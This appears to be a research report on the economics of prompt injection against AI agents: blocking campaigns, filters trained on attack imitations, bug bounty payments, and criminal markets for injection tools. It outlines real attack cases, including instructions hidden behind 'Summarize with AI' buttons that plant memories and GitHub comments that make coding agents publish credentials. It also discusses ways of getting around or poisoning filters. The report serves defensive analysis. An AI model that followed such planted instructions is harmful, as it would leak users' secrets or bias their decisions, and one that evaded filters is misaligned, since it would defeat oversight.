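Willison's view holds up well for mass attacks that repeat the same text. In the invented example, blocking the attack after one hour instead of 20 hours turns the attacker's $3,000 profit into an $800 loss and saves the victims $47,500. Fifty people still lose money, so the provider also needs a way to compensate them or reverse the payments.

#### Attacks on a single target

Blocking does almost nothing against an attack on one chosen victim, because the attack is over before anyone can recognise it. For example, the theft from Grok's cryptocurrency wallet took one disguised message. A later block may protect others, but the attacker already has the money.

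Monitoring can still help if the attacker practises on the provider's service. OpenAI says its monitors can catch people testing injections there before they use them on anyone. That would raise *F*, but not for an attacker who practises on their own computer with an open model.

#### Reworded attacks

Blocking an injection is much less effective when attackers can reword it. Suppose the provider blocks every version within an hour, but a new wording costs the attacker only $50. The first wave loses $800. Each later wave earns $250 and costs $50 to deliver and $50 to reword, for a profit of $150. After six more waves, the attacker is $100 ahead. To make the later waves unprofitable, the provider would have to raise the cost of rewording above $200 or block each new version within 15 minutes.

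If every victim receives a different text, the provider has to look for other things the attacks share, such as the account that receives the money or the website that receives the stolen data. Replacing these usually costs more than rewording a message. An attacker who has to open a new account for every few victims may lose most of the savings from automated rewording.

### How much a filter can learn from one attack

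A provider can also try to block the strategy behind an attack instead of its exact wording. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they took one successful example and had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations of it. They then trained a filter on the imitations and on harmless requests.

The new filter reduced the success rate of attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold. For variants absent from its training, such as requests in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from training on the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% with only the original examples and about 1.3% with the imitations added.

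Peng and colleagues also tested filters that look for text patterns. These worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants, which supports the critic's complaint about lists of bad prompts but not the claim that rapid blocking is irrelevant. In the invented example, a 15-fold reduction in *p* would end the profitable waves, because each delivery would earn a third of a cent and cost one cent.

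Injections may be harder to filter because they can hide in long, mostly harmless documents. But if many injections are rewordings of one trick, as Zorz describes, a filter that learned the trick might stop most of them. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a provider updates its filter may design attacks to get around it. Attackers may also corrupt the update itself by planting instructions in the example that the language model imitates, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates.

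### Cisco's system for rapid protection

The most detailed public account of how a company turns new attacks into blocks comes from Cisco, which sells filters for AI systems. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe the process:

1. Every night, software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It scores each threat, giving full weight to the importance of the technique and the credibility of the source, and half weight to the models affected and the ease of the attack.
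2. Analysts review the threats that score highly. If an attack has a recognisable form, they write a signature, a rule that matches patterns in text.
3. Staff run the signature against a large store of prompts to check that it doesn't block legitimate ones. They test it again in a copy of the live system, then release it to customers gradually.
4. Other software generates new examples of the attack, which Cisco uses to train its machine-learning detectors. These recognise a wider range of wordings than signatures do.
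5. Each new detector first runs in "shadow mode", where it scores customers' traffic but blocks nothing. Cisco then moves customers to it gradually and keeps the old version available in case something goes wrong.

The last two steps are slow. Swanda and colleagues say that releasing a new detector takes several days to weeks, mainly because it might block legitimate work. They point out that faulty updates from security vendors have broken customers' critical systems before. Signatures are faster, but the paper gives no figure in hours.

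The paper also gives no detection times, false-alarm rates or numbers of attacks stopped. Swanda and colleagues write that use by large businesses has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but without figures a buyer can't tell how effective the platform is.

Nightly collection would probably be too slow to stop the first campaign to use an attack. In the invented example, the injection would have reached 120,000 agents and earned $3,800 after 24 hours. Cisco also examines records from its customers, which could reveal an attack sooner. But its stated aim is to block attacks before they become common, and a nightly system is better suited to that. Criminals who copy a published attack pay almost nothing for *F*, so blocking the attack before they start could protect far more people than the first attacker reached.

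### What providers have disclosed

No provider appears to have published how long it takes to detect an injection campaign, or how many it blocked in 2026. The current version of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes systems that scan for and block attempts in real time, but gives no figures. Gavish gives no times for Google's quick fixes. OpenAI may have had few attacks to count at first, since the November 2025 version of its article reported no significant use of prompt injection by attackers.

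The closest public case involves Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. In February, Microsoft said it had introduced protections in Copilot and was still adding more. This confirms that the campaign was real and that Microsoft responded centrally, but not how quickly it acted or how many assistants had already stored the instruction.

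Providers do publish such figures for other threats. In March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that helps criminals run phishing campaigns. Microsoft (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, a drop of 92%. Volume fell by only about a third over March and April, then dropped 74% in May. These figures cover one service, so they don't show how many of its customers moved to another. But similar monthly counts for injections would at least show whether blocking shortens campaigns.

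### What central monitoring misses

When people run an open model on their own computers, no provider monitors all of their agents. Suppose 100,000 agents belong to 1,000 owners who share no information. Each owner has 100 agents, so an injection that works 1% of the time will succeed about once per owner. By the time an owner notices that success and blocks the injection, few of their agents are left to protect.

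Other services can fill part of this gap. Cisco can combine what it learns from many customers, and an email provider can remove an injection before any agent reads it. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to customers, announced a feature that detects injections in email and automatically quarantines those it is most confident about. The feature comes only with certain business subscriptions, and Microsoft revised its release timetable in September. It should help any agent that reads the mailbox, but it doesn't address injections on websites.

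Privacy also limits what a provider can inspect. Swanda and colleagues collect a customer's prompts only "when allowed", and otherwise have to test new detectors on synthetic or previously collected text. If only one customer in ten allowed inspection, the monitor that catches one success in 100 would catch only one in 1,000. In the invented example, the monitor would take 20 hours on average to notice the campaign, and the attacker would have made $3,000 by then.

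Some attacks also leave users nothing to report. Stuckey mentioned attackers who want only to bias an agent's opinion while it shops. The agent still finishes the task, recommends a real product and makes no suspicious payment. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can recognise successful attacks afterwards, but a biased recommendation may look the same as an ordinary mistake.

Blocking may also come too late to undo the harm. If an assistant has stored a planted instruction in its memory, as the companies targeting Copilot intended, it may keep favouring the company that planted it after the provider blocks the original button. The provider then has to find the stored instruction in every affected account and delete it.

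## What do bug bounties pay for injections, and what do the prices show?

Campaign blocking protects people only after an injection has reached somebody's agent. A vendor can sometimes learn of an injection earlier by offering a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report a flaw under published rules. Microsoft started a bounty program for its AI assistant in October 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now also pay for some reports of hijacked agents.

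Vendors mostly set bounties for working injections by the harm a flaw could do, so these public prices are not a reliable measure of what it costs to break an agent. Three vendors paid $100, $500 and $1,337 for versions of the same attack.

### What counts as a flaw

OpenAI (2026) published the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty in March, and Anthropic revised its public policy in May. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of its assistant. Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* summarise its terms.

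| Programme | What the attack must do | How reliably it must work | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information | At least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, and ways around content rules that cause no demonstrable harm |
| Google AI programme | Cause a security harm, such as an action the user didn't approve or the theft of data | Google must be able to verify it | Injections that only affect content, jailbreaks, alignment problems |
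| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Affect the security of someone other than the attacker | Reproducible on the latest version | Extracting the assistant's hidden instructions, and attacks that need unlikely actions by the user |
| Anthropic public bounty | Expose a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure or code | Reproducible from the report's steps | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |

All four bounty programs require an injection to have a consequence. An injection that only fills a summary with the word "cows" shows that the agent follows a stranger's instructions, but it would probably earn nothing.

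Anthropic's policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It excludes problems with what the model writes and accepts flaws in the software around it, and an injection can involve both. A researcher therefore has to show that the software let the hijacked model do damage.

### How much the vendors pay

News reports disagree about the maximum payout from OpenAI's safety bounty. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes. heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security* gives a range of $250 to $5,500 and reports that OpenAI had rewarded two cases by then.

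OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional software flaws pays far more. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced a rise in the bounty's maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports another increase this November. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex can now earn up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $172,000 with bonuses. For medium, high and critical flaws, the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average.

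OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, so a report of a hijacked agent could pay several times more if they class it as a security vulnerability. Typical payments are much smaller than the maximum. According to heise online, the security bounty paid about $590 on average in the spring, before the latest increase.

Google pays up to $20,000 for the worst "rogue actions" in its main products, and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise that to $30,000. Particle News reports maximums of $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data and $5,000 for flaws such as those that help a phishing attack. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's examples of qualifying injections, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of somebody's email. Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI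 products in the two years before it launched the program, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Microsoft's Copilot awards run from $250 to $30,000, but its price list has no entry for prompt injection. The closest entry is "inference manipulation", which pays at most $8,000, for a good report of a critical case. A poor report of a critical case earns $2,000. An injection could earn more if it leads to something with a higher award, such as running an attacker's code, because Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies.

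Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, reads business email and documents, which makes it an attractive target for injections. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. The bounty excluded flaws that Microsoft could address by changing only the documentation. Microsoft also listed prompt injection among the categories that earned a bonus in a live event.

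Under its policy, Anthropic may pay $100 at its discretion for such reports if they lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation. It pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities that stem from a single underlying problem. It treats flaws in its tools for GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs, as "non-core" unless they affect something more important.

### Three vendors paid for the same attack and published no advisory

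The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, hijacked three coding agents on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that all three read text that outsiders can write, such as comments and the titles of proposed changes. They also had access to credentials and to tools that could reveal them. An injection could make each agent publish its credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could read them.

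The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents needed no action by the victim, but the attack on Copilot worked only after someone at the victim's company assigned the planted issue to the agent.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub credentials. Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. GitHub at first called the Copilot attack a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek reports that it was $1,337.

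| Vendor | Paid | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one of the agent's tools and updated its security documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Called the problem a known limitation of the design |

Guan told SecurityWeek that these fixes left the main weakness in place. Google's agent kept the same tools, so an injection that got past the new instructions could do the same damage. Anthropic removed one tool instead of limiting the agent to the tools a security review needs. Guan thinks a revised injection would still work against Anthropic's agent, but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

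#### Who didn't find out

None of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, an identifier in a public list of known software flaws. Businesses use scanners that check their software against this list, so the scanners won't report a flaw that isn't on it.

This matters most to people who still run an old version. Many developers keep each tool in their automated jobs at a set version so that an update can't break anything. They could learn that their version was vulnerable only by noticing a change in Anthropic's documentation or reading Guan's account.

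Injection flaws can be given CVEs. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, lists one from August 2025 for a flaw that let an injection turn off GitHub Copilot's approval step, and OpenAI (2025) has a policy of assigning CVEs to security flaws that outsiders report in its products. There is still a reasonable case for treating injections differently from other flaws, because an advisory normally lists a safe version and no version of an agent is completely safe from injections. The Next Web acknowledges that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws. But users had to install the fix themselves in this case, so even an advisory about a partial fix would have helped them.

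#### What the payments covered

The three payments total $1,937. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for the Cline attacker, that would cover about 19 hours of work between the three team members, who found the attack, adapted it to three products and dealt with three vendors. Google may have chosen its $1,337 payment partly as a joke, since "1337" is an old hacker spelling of "elite".

Anthropic paid $100, about the price of an hour's work, for a flaw it rated as nearly the worst possible. Its current policy sets the same sum for reports that lead to a change in documentation, but that policy dates from six months after the payment, so the match is weak evidence at best that Anthropic paid on that basis.

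The flaw could have been worth far more to a criminal, since a similar injection very likely led to the release of an altered version of Cline's software.

### Can an unclaimed reward measure security?

In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed using rewards to measure how hard a system is to break. Suppose a vendor offers $10,000 for any new flaw in its product. If a skilled person could find one for $3,000, they would make $7,000. If the offer is well known and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs more than $10,000. The vendor can then raise the reward until somebody claims it, and use that amount as an estimate of the discovery cost *F*.

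This would be useful for AI agents because it would replace a laboratory estimate of *F* with one based on the behaviour of people who have money at stake. A buyer could also compare two agents by their unclaimed rewards.

But the argument assumes that anyone who finds a flaw gets paid. If *R* is the payment a researcher expects for a successful report, and *a* is the chance that the vendor accepts it, the search is worthwhile only when *a* × *R* is greater than *F*. An unclaimed reward therefore shows only that

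*F* > *a* × *R*

Suppose a programme advertises "up to $7,500", but researchers expect about $2,000 for a typical success and think the vendor will accept one report in four. They then expect about $500 per report on average, so if nobody claims the reward, *F* is probably above $500. The advertised figure would suggest a much higher minimum.

Payments that researchers do claim are hard to interpret too. Guan's $100 doesn't put an upper limit on *F*, because researchers may put in more than $100 worth of effort. They also work for reputation, curiosity and future jobs, and they often don't know the payment in advance.

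#### Prices follow harm and budgets

The searches in *SecPO* suggest that a bounty can be far larger than the cost of finding an injection. An attacker who gave up early on difficult tasks would have paid about $24 for each task broken on GPT-5.5. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's maximum bounty is $7,500, about 300 times as much.

OpenAI's bounty has stricter requirements than the test in *SecPO*. An injection in that test had to work only once, in a simulated job with no other safeguards around the model. OpenAI asks for one that works at least half the time on a real product, does real harm and is new to the company. So $24 of computing wouldn't necessarily earn someone $7,500.

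Bounty size is a poor measure of how hard it is to get a model to obey an injection. Microsoft's list sets rewards by type, severity and report quality, with no criterion for effort. Google pays four times as much for a rogue action as for help with phishing, even if the same wording would produce both.

OpenAI quadrupled its typical rewards this November, but its products did not become four times harder to break. A vendor may raise its prices because it receives too few good reports, which is how Schechter's method is supposed to work. It may also raise them because it has more money or worries more about the damage a flaw could do.

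0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' products, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and the coding tool Cursor. It offers $2,500 to $7,500 for an attack that makes an application change data without permission, and $5,000 to $15,000 for one that makes it run commands. The $15,000 maximum is twice the reported maximum of OpenAI's safety bounty, but neither programme's prices measure what it actually costs to hijack Atlas.

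#### Many reports describe one weakness

Schechter's method works best when a product has separate flaws. Each payment leads to a repair, the easy flaws disappear, and the next one costs more to find. Injections don't run out this way, because they all depend on the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

Vendors try to avoid paying repeatedly for the same problem. Microsoft generally won't pay for a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix. Anthropic warns that reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt will probably count as duplicates, because it is working on a broad fix. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first.

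These rules lower *a*, sometimes drastically. If 20 researchers find the same injection and only the first gets $5,000, they earn an average of $250 each. They may stop looking even though the attack is easy, and the drop in reports could be mistaken for security.

Willison's list shows how often the same design mistake recurs. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of injection flaws in different vendors' products, and several used the same route to send stolen data out. More recently, Microsoft disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose secret credentials when an agent read untrusted material. The flaw closely resembles the one Guan had reported to Anthropic. A duplicate report has no value to a vendor that already knows about the problem, even though criminals can still profit from the attack as long as it works.

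#### The same injection can succeed and then fail

An injection may work on one run and fail on the next, whereas a conventional exploit usually works every time under the same conditions. A vendor therefore has to decide how often an injection must work to qualify for a bounty.

OpenAI's 50% rule excludes attacks that succeed by luck, but it also excludes some that could make money. In the invented example used throughout, an injection that worked 20% of the time would repay the $1,000 search after about 1,000 deliveries but couldn't earn this bounty. An unclaimed reward therefore gives no evidence about injections that work less than half the time, which may be much cheaper to find.

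The rule is also hard to apply near the boundary. Suppose staff try each injection ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. An injection with a true success rate of 50% would fail this test 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time. More trials would reduce these errors, but each trial takes computing and staff time. Vendors also keep changing their models, so an attack that worked when the researcher reported it may fail when staff check it.

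#### A bounty closer to Schechter's idea

Some jailbreak bounties avoid part of this problem by setting a fixed challenge. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an earlier safeguard.

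Entrants know exactly what they have to achieve, and they have much less room to argue about harm. But OpenAI's programme is private, so an unclaimed reward would be evidence only about the people it admits. The reward is also high partly because a biological attack would be much worse than a stolen email.

A vendor could set up something similar for injections. It could define a list of harmful actions, publish the number of test runs, pay for every attack that meets the standard, and raise the reward each month until somebody claims it. This would give a far better estimate of *F* than any current injection bounty. But a high *F* wouldn't prove that attacks are unprofitable, because an attacker who reaches enough agents can still recover *F*.

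### Reports are cheap to write and expensive to check

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other businesses, counted a 210% rise in valid AI vulnerability reports and a 540% rise in prompt injection reports in its *2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, according to EC-Council University's *AI Bug Bounties*. HackerOne also put the year's payments for flaws of all kinds at $81 million. Both organisations have an interest in making this work look lucrative, since HackerOne sells bounty programmes and EC-Council University sells courses for people who want to take part in them.

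Companies released more agents and opened more bounties for them, and more people looked for flaws, so the growth doesn't show that agents became easier to hijack. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting total, since a 540% rise could be from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

Language models have made it easier both to find flaws and to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. The pause doesn't apply to Google's AI bounty. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Google had complained in March about AI-written reports of imaginary or trivial bugs. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, and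 *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) links the change to AI-generated reports.

Vendors also have to pay staff to check every report, including the invalid ones. Suppose a report takes half an hour to check at $100 an hour, or $50. The vendor then spends $250 on checking for each valid report if one in five is valid, and $2,500 if one in 50 is, which may be more than the bounty. Injection reports probably take longer to check than most, because staff have to run the agent repeatedly and decide whether the result was harmful.

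Vendors are trying to move this cost back to the people who submit reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical or false reports written by AI. OpenAI now multiplies its payments for high-quality reports and gives larger bonuses to researchers with a good record. A private programme can admit only people the vendor already trusts.

These measures make sense for a vendor with limited staff, but they make an unclaimed reward even harder to interpret. When a vendor closes a programme or admits fewer people, rewards go unclaimed for reasons unrelated to security. A newcomer with a real injection may also give up if their report sits in a queue behind hundreds of fake ones.

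The number of researchers who earn bounties is still growing. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says that Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 people in the latest year of its bounties, compared with $17 million to 344 people the year before. The average fell from about $49,000 a person to $36,000. These figures cover all of Microsoft's products, so we can't tell from them what happened to the price of injections. They are consistent with a market in which AI tools let more people find flaws and each person earns less.

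### What contest prizes buy

A contest can buy many injections at a low price each. Gray Swan's injection arena paid $40,000 in prizes, which was less than $5 per successful attack. OpenAI's security bounty was paying an average of $590 per report in the spring, so the same $40,000 would have bought about 68 reports.

Those 68 reports might still be worth more than the arena's attacks to a vendor with a product to repair. A bounty report describes a flaw in a live system and usually includes the steps to reproduce it, whereas the arena's attacks targeted simulated jobs, and many were variations on the same few templates. But developers need large numbers of examples to compare models, train them and check whether old attacks still work, and buying those one at a time through a bounty would be far too expensive.

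The contest price is also a poor measure of effort. The prize pool averages $86 for each of the 464 participants, some of whom must have spent days on the contest. Participants also compete for rank and reputation, and most can expect to win little or no money.

Public challenges to break a single product differ from other bounties because the offer itself gives the vendor publicity, and if nobody wins, the vendor can advertise that too. Cawley (2026), in *This security company is offering $10,000 to anyone able to hack*, reported in November on a $10,000 prize for defeating a tool that protects AI agents. The article's tags identify the vendor as Cato Networks.

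A prize like this is weak evidence of the tool's security unless serious attackers take part, though it resembles Schechter's test. Someone who thought they had a 5% chance of winning $10,000 would expect to earn $500, which covers five hours at $100 an hour. If everyone capable of beating the tool stops after five hours for that reason, the prize will go unclaimed even if a week's work would have won it.

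## Is there a market for injections?

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it for a bounty or sell it to people who will use it. The market for such sales is well established, and advertised prices for phone exploits reach millions of dollars. The only public evidence of a similar market for prompt injections is a few advertisements for cheap subscriptions. No broker appears to publish a price for an injection against an AI agent.

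### How people buy and sell exploits

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a device or take control of it. Brokers buy exploits from their developers and resell them, often to governments. The brokers pay the most for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, called zero-days.

Unlike a vendor, which pays for a flaw to repair it, a broker needs the flaw to stay unrepaired, because a patch makes the exploit useless. Fortune (2016) described how the broker Exodus therefore offered a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet, on top of payments that were generally higher than vendors' bounties. Brokers also want to be the only buyer, since every extra user makes it more likely that somebody will notice the attack.

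Contracts for these sales rarely become public, but a criminal case revealed several. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight of the company's tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes the deals from court documents. The first tool sold for $240,000 in cryptocurrency, with further payments once the broker confirmed that it worked. Williams would also be paid for updates, such as a new version that got past a patch. For the last tool, the broker agreed to pay $300,000 in the first month and $200,000 in two later instalments.

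Staged payments let the buyer test an exploit before paying in full, and give the seller a reason to stay quiet and keep it working. They didn't guarantee exclusivity in Williams's case. He kept selling to Operation Zero even after he discovered that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the same code.

### Offers, asking prices and confirmed sales

Most published exploit prices are offers stating the most a broker might pay. In September 2023, Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a complete attack on an iPhone or Android phone, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. SC Media reports that another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits in 2024. Crowdfense's highest offer was $9 million for an attack that arrives by text message and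 needs no action from the victim, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

The confirmed payments to Williams were much smaller. His contracts were for more than $4 million, or about $500,000 per tool, but he received about $1.3 million, or $160,000 per tool. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* confirms the written contracts and the follow-on payments. Prosecutors haven't revealed which devices or programs the tools attacked, so we can't tell whether Operation Zero paid less than it advertised for comparable tools.

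A broker can advertise a huge sum without having the money, since it owes nothing until somebody delivers. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) investigated a company that offered million-dollar payouts for exploits. Two convicted felons ran it, and their recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

Asking prices on criminal forums are even weaker evidence, because the seller may have nothing that works. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a supposedly new $200,000 exploit for Microsoft's email server. The seller cited flaws that Microsoft had patched in 2021.

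Sellers also seem unsure what to charge. Red Hot Cyber (2025) found a forum auction for a flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for the website software, with a buy-now price of $6,000. KELA, a security vendor, describes an auction for what looks like the same flaw at $1,500. The seller asking $6,000 required payment through a guarantor, a third party who handles the money so that neither side has to trust the other.

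### The injection tools that Proofpoint found

The clearest evidence that anyone is trying to sell injections is in *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post by the email security vendor Proofpoint. Proofpoint found advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that put injections into emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month.

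Proofpoint's researchers saw samples of what the tools produce, so the sellers had at least built something. But the researchers called the methods experimental, and their post reports no test of whether an agent would obey the samples. They doubted that one sample would work, because an agent might never process the part of the file that held the instructions. They didn't report whether anyone had bought a subscription.

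In August, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had seen criminals exploring and testing, but had found no specific attacks that used these tools. Proofpoint guesses that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. It expects that to change soon, though it sells protection and so has a commercial interest in that forecast.

In the invented example used throughout this report, each delivery earns the attacker four cents after costs. A $150 subscription would pay for itself after 3,750 deliveries, compared with 25,000 for an injection that cost $1,000 to find. This assumes the tool's injections also work 1% of the time.

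Whether the tools can reach 1% depends on the wording they use. A program that puts a criminal's instructions in a calendar invitation saves some delivery work, but the expensive part is finding instructions that a current model will follow. Proofpoint's account does not show that the tools find such instructions.

### How often criminal AI products disappoint their buyers

Two other security vendors published accounts of the wider criminal market for AI in 2026, and both found a lot of exaggeration. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that some services are useful, but many are public models repackaged at inflated prices. Many others are short-lived, deceptive or new names for old products. The creator of one famous criminal chatbot shut it down in 2023, and later products with its name share none of its code.

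Entry-level services cost a few dozen dollars, while the most advanced systems can cost thousands. Rapid7 treats these prices as rough indications, because fraud, rebranding and police action keep changing them. At the cheap end, criminals often use free tools or stolen accounts with ordinary AI companies instead of specialist products.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes several products that sellers advertised in spring 2026 but does not verify their claims. One advertisement used almost the same words as a post that someone else had published on X the day before. Another seller had drawn complaints that went to the forums' arbitrators, though the parties seem to have resolved them. Sophos also found sellers using "AI" to market older hacking tools whose new features mainly added convenience.

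Neither company gives a failure rate, so we don't know what share of these products work as advertised. Their findings are a reason to doubt the advertisements Proofpoint found, but neither company tested injection tools, so we can't conclude that those tools are fakes.

### Why injections may sell as cheap subscriptions

No one has published sales figures for injections, so what follows is reasoning about how they differ from phone exploits.

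A broker can learn most of what it needs to know about a phone exploit by testing it on a few phones. But an injection works only some of the time, so a buyer would need many trials to estimate its value.

The provider can also change the model without notice. An update to a centrally run agent takes effect for everyone at once, and it may stop an injection the provider has never heard of. A phone maker, by contrast, has to release a patch and wait for people to install it, and the seller may be able to adapt the exploit in the meantime. Suppose an injection would earn its buyer $1,000 a day. The buyer could pay up to $100,000 if it were sure to last 100 days, but only $2,000 if the buyer could count on only two.

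Buyers would find it very hard to check that an injection is exclusive, because the seller can reword it in seconds and sell each version to somebody else. Even an honest seller can't promise that nobody else will find the same trick, since contestants in Gray Swan's arena found templates that worked on several families of models.

Sellers also have trouble proving that an injection works, because a buyer who reads it no longer needs to pay for it. The seller could show only the result, but a faked result might look identical. If the seller demonstrates the injection on the buyer's own agent, the buyer can find the text in the agent's records. A guarantor can hold the payment, but may have to read and test the injection to settle a dispute, and could then steal it. Sellers of conventional exploits face this problem too, but an established broker can reassure buyers because it has a reputation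 to protect and can sign a contract, while an anonymous forum seller has much less to offer.

If buyers can't tell good injections from bad ones, the sellers of good ones may leave the market. Suppose one advertised injection in five works, and a working one is worth $1,000. A buyer who can't tell which ones work should pay no more than $200. A seller who spent $500 to find a working injection would lose money at that price, so they would use it themselves or report it for a bounty. The injections left on the market would then be worse on average, and buyers would offer even less.

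A monthly subscription avoids some of these difficulties. The buyer risks only $150 a month and can cancel if the tool stops working. The seller can replace injections that no longer work and doesn't have to promise exclusivity. With 200 subscribers, the seller would take in $30,000 a month. But all 200 would use output from the same generator, so a provider that learned to recognise that output could block them all at once.

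The $150 price may have a simpler explanation. The tools may be bad, or the sellers may be copying the rest of the criminal AI market, where Rapid7 found subscriptions increasingly common. Expensive private sales could also exist. A spy who wanted access to one company's agent might pay a lot for an injection that reliably worked on it, and neither side would advertise the deal.

The lack of public broker prices for injections is therefore only weak evidence that brokers don't buy them. Crowdfense's 2024 list is also older than most of today's agents. SC Media reports that Crowdfense had just expanded the list to cover business software, messaging apps, and the Wi-Fi and radio components of phones. Mozilla's 0DIN does publish prices for attacks on agents, but it is a bounty programme, not a broker that leaves flaws unfixed so its customers can use them.

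### The $25 WordPress flaw

Even where a market price exists, it can be far above the cost of discovery. In July 2026, security researcher Adam Kues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find an attack that lets an anonymous visitor take over a standard WordPress site. The model produced the full attack in just over ten hours. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $25, half a week's allowance on a $200 subscription. If a broker would have paid $500,000, the price was about 20,000 times the computing cost.

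The $500,000 figure is the less well supported of the two. Searchlight Cyber, the security vendor that employs Kues, gives it only in the title and names no broker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* says only that brokers would "reportedly" pay up to that much. Other published prices are lower. Paganini (2021), in *Zerodium will pay $300K for WordPress RCE exploits*, reported that the broker Zerodium had temporarily tripled its offer to $300,000, which implies a usual price of $100,000. Positive Technologies found a seller asking $105,000 in May 2026 for an attack on WordPress's core software.

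The $25 also understates the full cost. Kues spent the next day working out what the model had done and writing a report. Two days of skilled work at $100 an hour would add $1,600. The $25 also leaves out failed searches. If only one in 100 similar searches succeeded, the computing would cost $2,500 per success. Together, these corrections would bring the total to $4,100, but Zerodium's usual offer is still about 24 times as much.

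A gap this large should attract more sellers. In November, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) described how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours with two free AI models and found a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. If many people can do this, sellers will have to compete on price, and brokers will be less confident that a flaw they buy will stay secret. Advertised offers may take a while to reflect these changes.

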